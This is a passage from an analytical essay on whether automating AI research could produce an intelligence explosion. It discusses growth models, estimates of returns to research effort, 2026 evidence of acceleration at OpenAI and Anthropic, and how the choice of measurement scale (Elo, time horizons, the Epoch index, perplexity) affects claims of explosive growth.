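Growth can also be very slow even when shrinking gains put no ceiling on capability. If the first generation improves capability by 10%, the second by 5%, the third by 3.3% and so on, with each gain equal to 10% divided by the number of the generation, capability eventually passes every level. But a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations. An argument for an intelligence explosion therefore has to show that the gains don't shrink too quickly, not just that there is always room for improvement.

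*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares repeated self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. The reaction dies out if that number is below one, grows steadily if it is slightly above one, and explodes if it is well above one. In the case Yudkowsky calls a "fizzle", each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, as in many search problems. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might then achieve only slightly more than a single copy.

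Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against a fizzle. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later gains in intelligence do not seem to have been exponentially harder. Yudkowsky admits that this is greatly oversimplified. The comparison does count against the most pessimistic view, at least for brains up to the human level, but it does not show how hard it would be to build anything far above that level.

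### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.

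His example closest to AI is computer chips. According to an economic review that Thorstad cites, the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law is the observation that chip capacity doubles about every two years, and the industry kept up this pace only by using vastly more labour and money.

This looks less damaging when we compare it with how much the chips improved. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the period, a gain of roughly three million times. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over those doublings, so each one took, on average, only about 14% more effort than the one before. If the chips had been doing the research, as in Solomonoff's model, and each doubling of their capacity had doubled the research they did, research effort would have grown much faster than the effort each new doubling required.

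In reality people did most of the research, and better chips did not make them twice as productive. Thorstad's evidence shows that progress takes increasing effort when the researchers don't improve along with the product. Supporters of the explosion argument can accept this, because they expect AI researchers to improve faster than the problems get harder. But they can't apply the chip figures directly to AI because, as GovAI points out, such figures count all research spending, including equipment. If AI provides more labour but no more equipment, each increase in labour will achieve less.

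Thorstad also doubts that fast growth would last. A 1960 model fitted past world population with a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. GovAI accepts that physical limits must eventually slow AI progress too, so the disagreement is about how far AI could get first.

Thorstad argues that claims of sustained, extremely fast growth are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. That demand is reasonable for Bostrom's hyperbolic model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and goes to infinity after 18 months. It is less of a problem for someone who expects AI to improve a hundredfold and then level off. Even growth at a constant rate can be slow or fast. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, but 20 years with a doubling every two years.

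### A model that tracks efficiency instead of intelligence

Recent economic models don't require anyone to define or measure intelligence. They assume AI that can do all AI research as well as people, and track its computing efficiency, A (how much research it does with a given amount of computing power). If a laboratory's computers can run 10,000 AI researchers and the computing power each one uses is halved, the same computers can run 20,000.

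Ord explains how this can produce an explosion, starting from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that represents how productive each one is.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 41% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work or have to wait for each other.
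- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage has halved by the time A has quadrupled.

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, the number of researchers is the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

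dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, everything before the final A is constant, and the equation reduces to the growth equation from the beginning of the debate, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth is therefore exponential if λ equals β, hyperbolic if λ is larger, and slower than exponential if β is larger.

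The table shows A for three exponents, starting from 1, with a rate constant of 1 per year.

| Year | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With an exponent of 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)⁵, which reaches 32 after five years. With an exponent of 1.2, it is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)⁵, which goes to infinity at year 5 because the denominator reaches zero.

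After one year, the highest figure is less than a quarter above the lowest, so a laboratory with rough measurements might not be able to tell which curve it was on until much later. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that an equation of this kind is not enough on its own to determine how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

Progress continues even below the threshold. With an exponent of 0.8, A still reaches 100 after about seven and a half years, compared with three years at 1.2. Showing that λ is slightly smaller than β would therefore rule out a hyperbolic explosion, but not a hundredfold improvement within a decade.

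The model avoids the vagueness objection, but Ord acknowledges that it describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and not really one of intelligence. He regards it as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more capable whenever that worked better.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research ability as a single quantity. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

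In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the efficiency with which it does them. Extra progress in one can't make up for a lack of progress in the other. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of 9,000 more, having AI do a larger share of the tasks will never bring the total above 10,000, because the same computers have to cover all the new tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. The model thus gives an exact condition for an explosion using a small capability bundle, with two measurable parts and no overall score.

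### Estimates of the returns to research effort

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence about the threshold by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers working on it had grown. If both grow at steady rates, the extra researchers must be exactly offsetting the extra difficulty, and the software's growth rate divided by the researchers' growth rate equals λ/β. For example, if software efficiency doubles twice a year while the number of researchers doubles once a year, the ratio is 2.

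Researchers in this field usually call this ratio *r*, or the returns to research effort. Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead. Both have a threshold of 1, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

Forethought measured software progress mainly in language models. One analysis found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. Another found that the cost of running models of equal quality had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, although part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimated a halving time of about 6 months for both training and running. To bring the ratio down to 1, the number of researchers would have to double at least that often, and they concluded that the number had probably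 grown more slowly.

Language models may be an unusually favourable case. Eth and Davidson also cite a broad survey of algorithms in which nearly half the types had hardly improved over several decades when used on very large problems. If AI research moved to a different kind of system, progress might be much slower.

GovAI reports later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the returns in three areas of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include returns well below 1.

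GovAI used the averages of these estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, to calculate how fast progress might accelerate once AI does all the research. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. This assumes that returns stay the same and no other bottleneck appears.

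The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both assume that it would make progress at most twice as fast. Halving both λ and β leaves the returns unchanged and brings λ down to a more plausible 0.70. The tenfold acceleration would then take about 32 months instead of 17. So people who agree on the returns to research effort could still disagree by almost a factor of two about how fast an explosion would be.

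The estimates of returns may be too high or too low. GovAI notes that computing power grew very fast during the years the data cover, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use. Economists have also mostly tested these equations on industries that grow by a few percent a year, far more slowly than an intelligence explosion would.

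Tadepalli's estimates are closer to the threshold, with returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli then ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random from its plausible range, and an explosion happened in 49% of them.

That figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of this differ tenfold. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments and training, so 49% is better read as the chance of an explosion if such shortages don't prevent one.

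Davidson and colleagues have since modelled progress in software and hardware together. According to GovAI, their 2026 paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that fast enough automation of both could lead to an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. GovAI adds that nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.

### How long each round takes

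Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain went straight back into the research. But real AI systems improve in steps, because developers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord argues that this delay, the generation time, matters at least as much as the size of each improvement.

The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses as an example, shows how much the time between rounds can matter. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team got each neutron to produce 1.0006 new ones on average. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch the instruments and shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because a few neutrons came out after a delay. If they had all come out at once, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, even though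 each neutron still produced only 1.0006 new ones.

In Ord's model, growth is singular only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and the gains from those rounds add up without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years. Capability then goes to infinity even if each round adds only one point. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, more than 12,000 fit into ten years, but because that number is finite, finite gains from each round still add up to a finite total.

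A minimum generation time rules out singular growth, even with proportionate gains, because infinitely many generations can't fit into a finite time. If each machine is 10% better than the last and every generation takes the same time, growth is only exponential. The proportionality thesis is therefore not sufficient for singular growth. It isn't necessary either, because a gain of one point per generation is enough if the generations get short fast enough. But gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on compound to no more than about 21%, however short the generations get.

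Growth can still be extremely fast without a singularity. The case with an exponent of 1.2 reached infinity after five years when improvements were continuous. If they arrive once every three months instead, A is about 2,400 after five years, having doubled in the last three months. Similarly, a score that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on would multiply by about 310 within a year, and Ord shows that this pattern doesn't lead to a singularity either.

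Nobody knows how short the generation time could become. GovAI reports that training a leading model can take three months or more. Laboratories could shorten this by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again. Other parts of the loop are much slower. For example, a new method of making chips can take decades to develop. Ord thinks growth would probably speed up as AI took over the research and shortened the rounds, continue at a fast exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off.

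### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Some people took the measurements as a sign that the loop had already begun to accelerate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure as a shared basis for safety standards.

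In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed, for METR, OpenAI's tests of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of its own computer code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the models' uncertainty about the next piece of text fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

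This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before, but weak evidence about feedback, because it measures the research's output and not its inputs. The same drop could come from AI researchers, more human researchers, larger training runs or a delayed success. The analysis also fits one straight line to the figures before February and another to those after it. That pattern is consistent with a single increase in speed, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should make progress keep accelerating.

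gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more ordinary explanation. For two years OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power that it had not been able to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, close to the change in the trend, as the product of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks that anyone who credits AI feedback should first rule it out. Later models should help to separate the two explanations, because a backlog runs out and a feedback loop does not, at least until returns diminish.

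Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities. A laboratory could therefore become much better at building AI researchers without any change in its models' pretraining loss.

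METR's separate finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is more informative, because METR also tried to work out why. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the finding implies for each:

- Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because the amount of useful labour grew a lot while capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
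- More labour increases the total research effort. Here he changed his view only slightly. Progress doubled although growth in computing power did not speed up, which counts against the idea that extra labour hardly helps without more computers. Computing power could still limit the speed-up to a few times today's pace.
- More effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks this stage is a bit stronger than he had believed, since some of the recent progress seems to have come from research being easier than expected.

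He concludes that the report makes an explosion more likely but that the outcome "could still go either way". He treats how soon AI will do all AI research as a separate question, on which he finds the evidence much stronger. AI could take over the research within a few years and make it much faster, but progress might then stay at the new speed.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the speedup at Anthropic (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024, a thread still active after METR's report came out). OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training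 later. METR credits AI assistance, but much of its evidence is unpublished, so outsiders can't easily decide between the two explanations.

If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling came from one very productive idea and is weak evidence of how many more such ideas remain. If METR is right, AI is already contributing a great deal to its own improvement, but one doubling can't show whether the next will come sooner. GovAI says that to estimate the returns properly, researchers need to know how AI companies divide their spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research.

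## How the choice of scale affects claims of explosive growth

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. A figure like "seven times faster" depends on the scale researchers use to measure AI systems. On a different scale, the same systems might show steady or even slowing progress.

### Rankings and distances

Suppose a company releases a better AI system every year. The table gives the scores of five such systems on three scales. Scale B is the base-2 logarithm of scale A, so it rises by one point whenever A doubles. Scale C is 2 raised to the power of A.

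| Year | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 65,536 |

All three scales put the systems in the same order, but growth is exponential on A, linear on B and faster than exponential on C. The systems' capabilities and arrival dates are the same in every column.

Two one-metre sticks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre stick, so "twice as long" has a meaning that doesn't depend on which numerical scale we choose. Nobody knows a way to combine minds that would give "twice as intelligent" a similar meaning. For example, two equally good chess players who consult each other are not obviously equivalent to one player who is twice as good.

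Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. In his example, each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker. If humans score 1 both on his scale and on a new scale that adds one point for every tenfold increase on his, then each machine scores 0.041 points more than its maker on the new scale. The percentage gain therefore shrinks from 4.1% in the first generation to 1.4% in the fiftieth, so the proportionality thesis is false on the new scale, though true on the old one. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations on the old scale and 2,392 on the new one.

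The same change can hide a feedback loop. If capability A grows exponentially, then A = A₀eᵏᵗ and its natural logarithm, B, is ln A₀ + kt, a straight line. Ord shows that the growth equation dA/dt = kA then becomes dB/dt = k. More capable systems improve faster in the first equation, but in the second, capability seems to make no difference to the speed of progress. So the shape of a curve alone is not enough to tell whether AI is helping to improve itself.

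Chalmers responds by accepting only measures that fit people's intuitive judgements of intelligence reasonably well, but intuition may not be precise enough to choose a scale. For example, he defines a superintelligence as a system that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Most people feel sure that humans are far beyond mice, but hardly anyone has an intuition about whether to measure that gap as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the human scores 1,000. Superintelligence then starts at 1,000,000 if we use the ratio and at 1,999 if we use the difference. If each generation of machines scores 10% higher than the last, machines that start at the human's score need 73 generations to reach the first figure and 8 to reach the second.

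Thorstad points out that even the phrase "accelerating growth" has two meanings. Growth from 1 to 2 to 4 is accelerating if we measure the points gained at each step, but steady if we measure the percentage increase. He notes that "growth rate" usually refers to percentages, and by that standard exponential growth does not accelerate.

### Exponential computing power and linear scores

Thorstad uses measures of performance to argue that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If performance is a fair guide to intelligence, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

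A supporter of the explosion argument could avoid this conclusion by treating intelligence as proportional to hardware, but Thorstad thinks the result would be absurd. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. He argues that anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what kind of intelligence grew so much, why more of it should bring a proportionate ability to design AI, and why a machine thousands of times more intelligent than the average person should have godlike powers.

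Part of the absurdity comes from the choice of scale. A 33-million-fold increase is also 25 doublings, and if each doubling counts as one point, computers have gained 25 points since 1972, which sounds unremarkable. Thorstad's demand still applies to both descriptions, because neither figure measures what the computers can do.

Ord replies to the evidence from chess and Go that Elo ratings, which researchers usually use to measure skill at these games, are already logarithmic. The Elo model gives every player a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. A player's rating is the logarithm of that strength, adjusted by arbitrary constants. With the usual constants, a player who leads by d points has odds of winning of 10^(d/400) to 1, so a 100-point lead gives odds of about 1.8 to 1.

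Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year and keeps playing against its original version. The table ignores draws.

| Year | Points gained | Odds of beating the original | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The chess rating rises linearly, while the odds of winning multiply by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. The share of games won rises quickly and then levels off near 100%. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential.

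Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning seem to be one for games. This weakens his evidence from chess and Go, but it doesn't show that intelligence is growing exponentially, because the odds are no more natural a measure than the ratings.

The reply is less useful for the other tasks. In a chaotic system like the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially, so each extra day of accurate forecasting requires starting measurements that are more precise by a roughly constant factor. Forecasters who add days at a steady rate could therefore show exponential progress by reporting the precision of their measurements, though a farmer who wants to know whether it will rain on Saturday cares how many days ahead the forecast is accurate. The right scale depends on what people want the system for. The explosion argument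 is about how much a system speeds up AI research, which neither chess ratings nor the length of a forecast measures.

### Claims that hold on more than one scale

Ord shows that if a quantity grows past every level before some date, it still does so under many changes of scale. He calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. For example, a quantity and its logarithm are similar, and if either grows past every level before some date, so does the other.

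In the hyperbolic case, a system's score might reach 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half, and so on, passing every level before the end of year 4. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling adds only one point, but infinitely many doublings occur before the end of year 4, so the singularity remains on the same date.

The claim that progress is faster than exponential is less robust to the choice of scale. The yearly systems in the first table improve faster than exponentially on scale C but not on A or B, though the three scales are similar in Ord's sense. He adds that progress can show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another. So critics who argue that AI research has diminishing returns have to specify the scale, just as supporters of the explosion argument do.

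Ord's result has limited practical use, because he considers singular growth the hardest kind to achieve. He also shows that measurements over a finite period cannot confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about how the curve continues. Most people who worry about an explosion expect very fast but finite growth, and a suitable scale can turn any finite stretch of steadily rising progress into a straight line.

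Claims about how much sooner AI brings the same systems hold on every scale. If AI brings Ord's decade of progress in a year, systems that would have taken ten years without its help arrive in one, however we measure their intelligence. By contrast, "progress is twice as fast as it was two years ago" compares two different stretches of progress, say from 20 to 25 points and from 40 to 50, and the second may be twice as long on one scale but not on another.

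Nobody can observe how AI research would have gone without AI. Researchers can estimate it, as METR did when it credited AI assistance with most of the speed-up at Anthropic, but the main risk is then that their estimate is wrong, whatever scale they use.

### Time horizons

Some measures go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time between failures, which engineers often use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI system works in one-minute steps and gets 90% of them right, so it fails every 10 minutes on average. If its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month, it fails every 20 minutes after five months and every 100 minutes after nine. After ten months its accuracy is 100% and the time between failures is infinite, even though accuracy rose no faster in the tenth month than in the first.

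These two measures are not similar in Ord's sense, because one has no limit and the other stops at 100%. He compares this case to a mistake in the early study of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, not from the black hole itself.

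The same could happen with METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from a few examples or thinking creatively. Other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

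He also doubts that a rise in this measure would shorten the generation time much, because it tracks how long a system can work, not how quickly. A system that can work alone on a task for a month may still take the whole month to finish it.

The time horizon also mixes several abilities. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that the short tasks in METR's test tend to be easy ones, such as searching the web, while the long ones tend to need specialist knowledge, such as machine-learning programming. A rise from one hour to two may therefore reflect better knowledge of machine learning as much as a greater ability to keep working on a long task. The rise from one hour to two may also be a larger or smaller step than the rise from two to four.

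The measure also becomes less precise as systems improve. According to an Anthropic article reposted by the Chinese site 53AI, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR would need much longer tasks to detect an explosive rise in time horizons.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark covers only a small range of ability, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy test. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how it uses item response theory to place each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model doesn't have to take every test.

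Models of intermediate ability help put easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an old model scores 60% on an easy benchmark and 0% on a hard one, while a new model scores 100% and 40%. The new model is better, but these scores give little idea of how much better. A third model that scores 95% and 10% shows roughly how much harder the second benchmark is, which helps estimate the gap between the other two models.

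In a simple version of the method, a model's expected score depends on how far its capability is above the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The model scores 50% if the gap is 0, and 73%, 88% or 95% if it is 1, 2 or 3. Each additional point raises the percentage by less, but multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7. The index therefore resembles an Elo rating in which the models play against benchmarks instead of each other.

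Epoch AI estimated that the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year on average on this underlying scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In the simple version, a gain of 0.6 units multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, almost exactly as much as a gain of 100 Elo points does. The more sharply a benchmark separates strong and weak models, the larger this factor is.

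On the published index, which uses bigger numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. The index's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so a model that scores 154 isn't "10% more capable" than one that scores 140, just as a day at 22°C isn't 10% hotter than one at 20°C. Because only the differences between scores are meaningful, and not their ratios, the index can't be used to test the claim that each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker. Linear growth on the index is also compatible with exponential growth in the odds of success.

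The index can show whether progress has sped up on its own scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies began to train reasoning models. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both measures show that progress accelerated that year, but the speedup is more than twice as large on the index.

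A single index score also hides differences between abilities. For example, Hong found a gap between two models with about the same score when they were used on Epoch's own work.

### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposes that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He argues that most of a modern AI system's intelligence comes from training it to predict text, so the quality of its predictions is the best guide to advances in AI. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next piece of text, and the pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means about 2.5 options and a loss of 0.7 means about 2.

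Pachocki wants companies to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to go beyond each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The fall from 2.5 options to 2 sounds small, but the numbers alone don't show whether its effect on capabilities would be small.

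Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists them:

- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can change the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test.
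- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

The table shows the first problem in four OpenAI models. The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but it comes third on the index. This is a bigger disagreement than the one between a quantity and its logarithm, which always give the same order, because loss and the index measure different things. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

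The two measures give different dates for the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that most of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Epoch's index sped up during that period, in April 2024, whereas OpenAI's loss started falling fast only in February 2026. The index covers many companies and the loss figures only one, but somebody watching for the start of an explosion would still have to choose between dates nearly two years apart.

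Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress is not reflected in loss. The study covers reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models whose base versions predict text equally well, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores across all the models in the study (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on how far perplexity can improve could at most halve the speed of progress.

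Comparing models from different companies is harder still. AI models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total loss of 90. A second model predicts the passage equally well, so its total loss is also 90, but it splits the passage into 130 tokens. Its average loss is therefore 0.69, which is in the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, even though it predicts text no better than the first model. Measuring loss per letter instead of per token would remove this difference.

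*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a company could cheat under such a limit. A model that never used the letter Z might be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An inspector would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes in training.

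Pachocki himself acknowledges, among other problems, that nobody knows how low the loss can go, which matters especially for claims about growth. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect predictor, such as a name that a programmer picks at random, so the loss must stop falling somewhere above zero. A fall from 0.7 to 0.6 might be an ordinary step or nearly the last one possible. Capabilities might also keep rising after the loss stops falling, in which case the two would not be similar measures in Ord's sense.

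An imperfect number may be good enough for agreeing on limits. Larsen and colleagues support a cap on perplexity despite its faults, because companies could amend the standard later. Lorica notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki and Kaplan also disagree less than their dispute suggests, since Pachocki's proposal already mentions "other measurements". According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track several things, including overall capability, how well AI can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The research speedup is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, and it can be measured by comparing times, without a scale of intelligence.

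### Scales for a set of capabilities

Replacing intelligence with a set of capabilities removes the need for an overall score, but each capability still needs its own scale. In Chalmers's proof with G and H, any number that ranks systems correctly counts as a measure of a capability. He says only that one might also require the number's size to correspond to the degree of the capability. But his first premise compares ratios, so it can be true on one measure of programming ability and false on another that ranks systems in the same order.

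Rescaling doesn't change which of two systems has the higher average if one beats the other at every capability. Otherwise it can, even when everyone agrees on the weights. Suppose one system scores 75 at programming, 65 at planning experiments and 70 at analysing results, while a second scores 90, 40 and 80. With equal weights, both average 70. If we square the programming scores and divide them by 100, they still range from 0 to 100 and rank the systems in the same order, but the second system now has the higher average, 67 to 64.

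Some capabilities have a natural scale. In the efficiency model, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so "twice as efficient" has a definite meaning. The cost of a training run and the time a project takes also have natural scales. Tadepalli's other quantity, the share of research tasks that AI can do, has a clear meaning too, but it can't grow a hundredfold once it is above 1%. Programming ability and research judgement have no natural scale, so a claim that either has doubled means little until somebody specifies what has doubled.

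The problem of scale arises even in chess, where nobody disputes what winning is, so it doesn't come from the vagueness of "intelligence". Critics of the concept therefore can't solve it by insisting on narrower abilities. They also can't use it to show that an explosion won't happen, because changing the scale doesn't change the machines or when they arrive. It does count against any argument that depends on AI becoming 10% or 100 times more capable but gives no unit that makes the figure meaningful.

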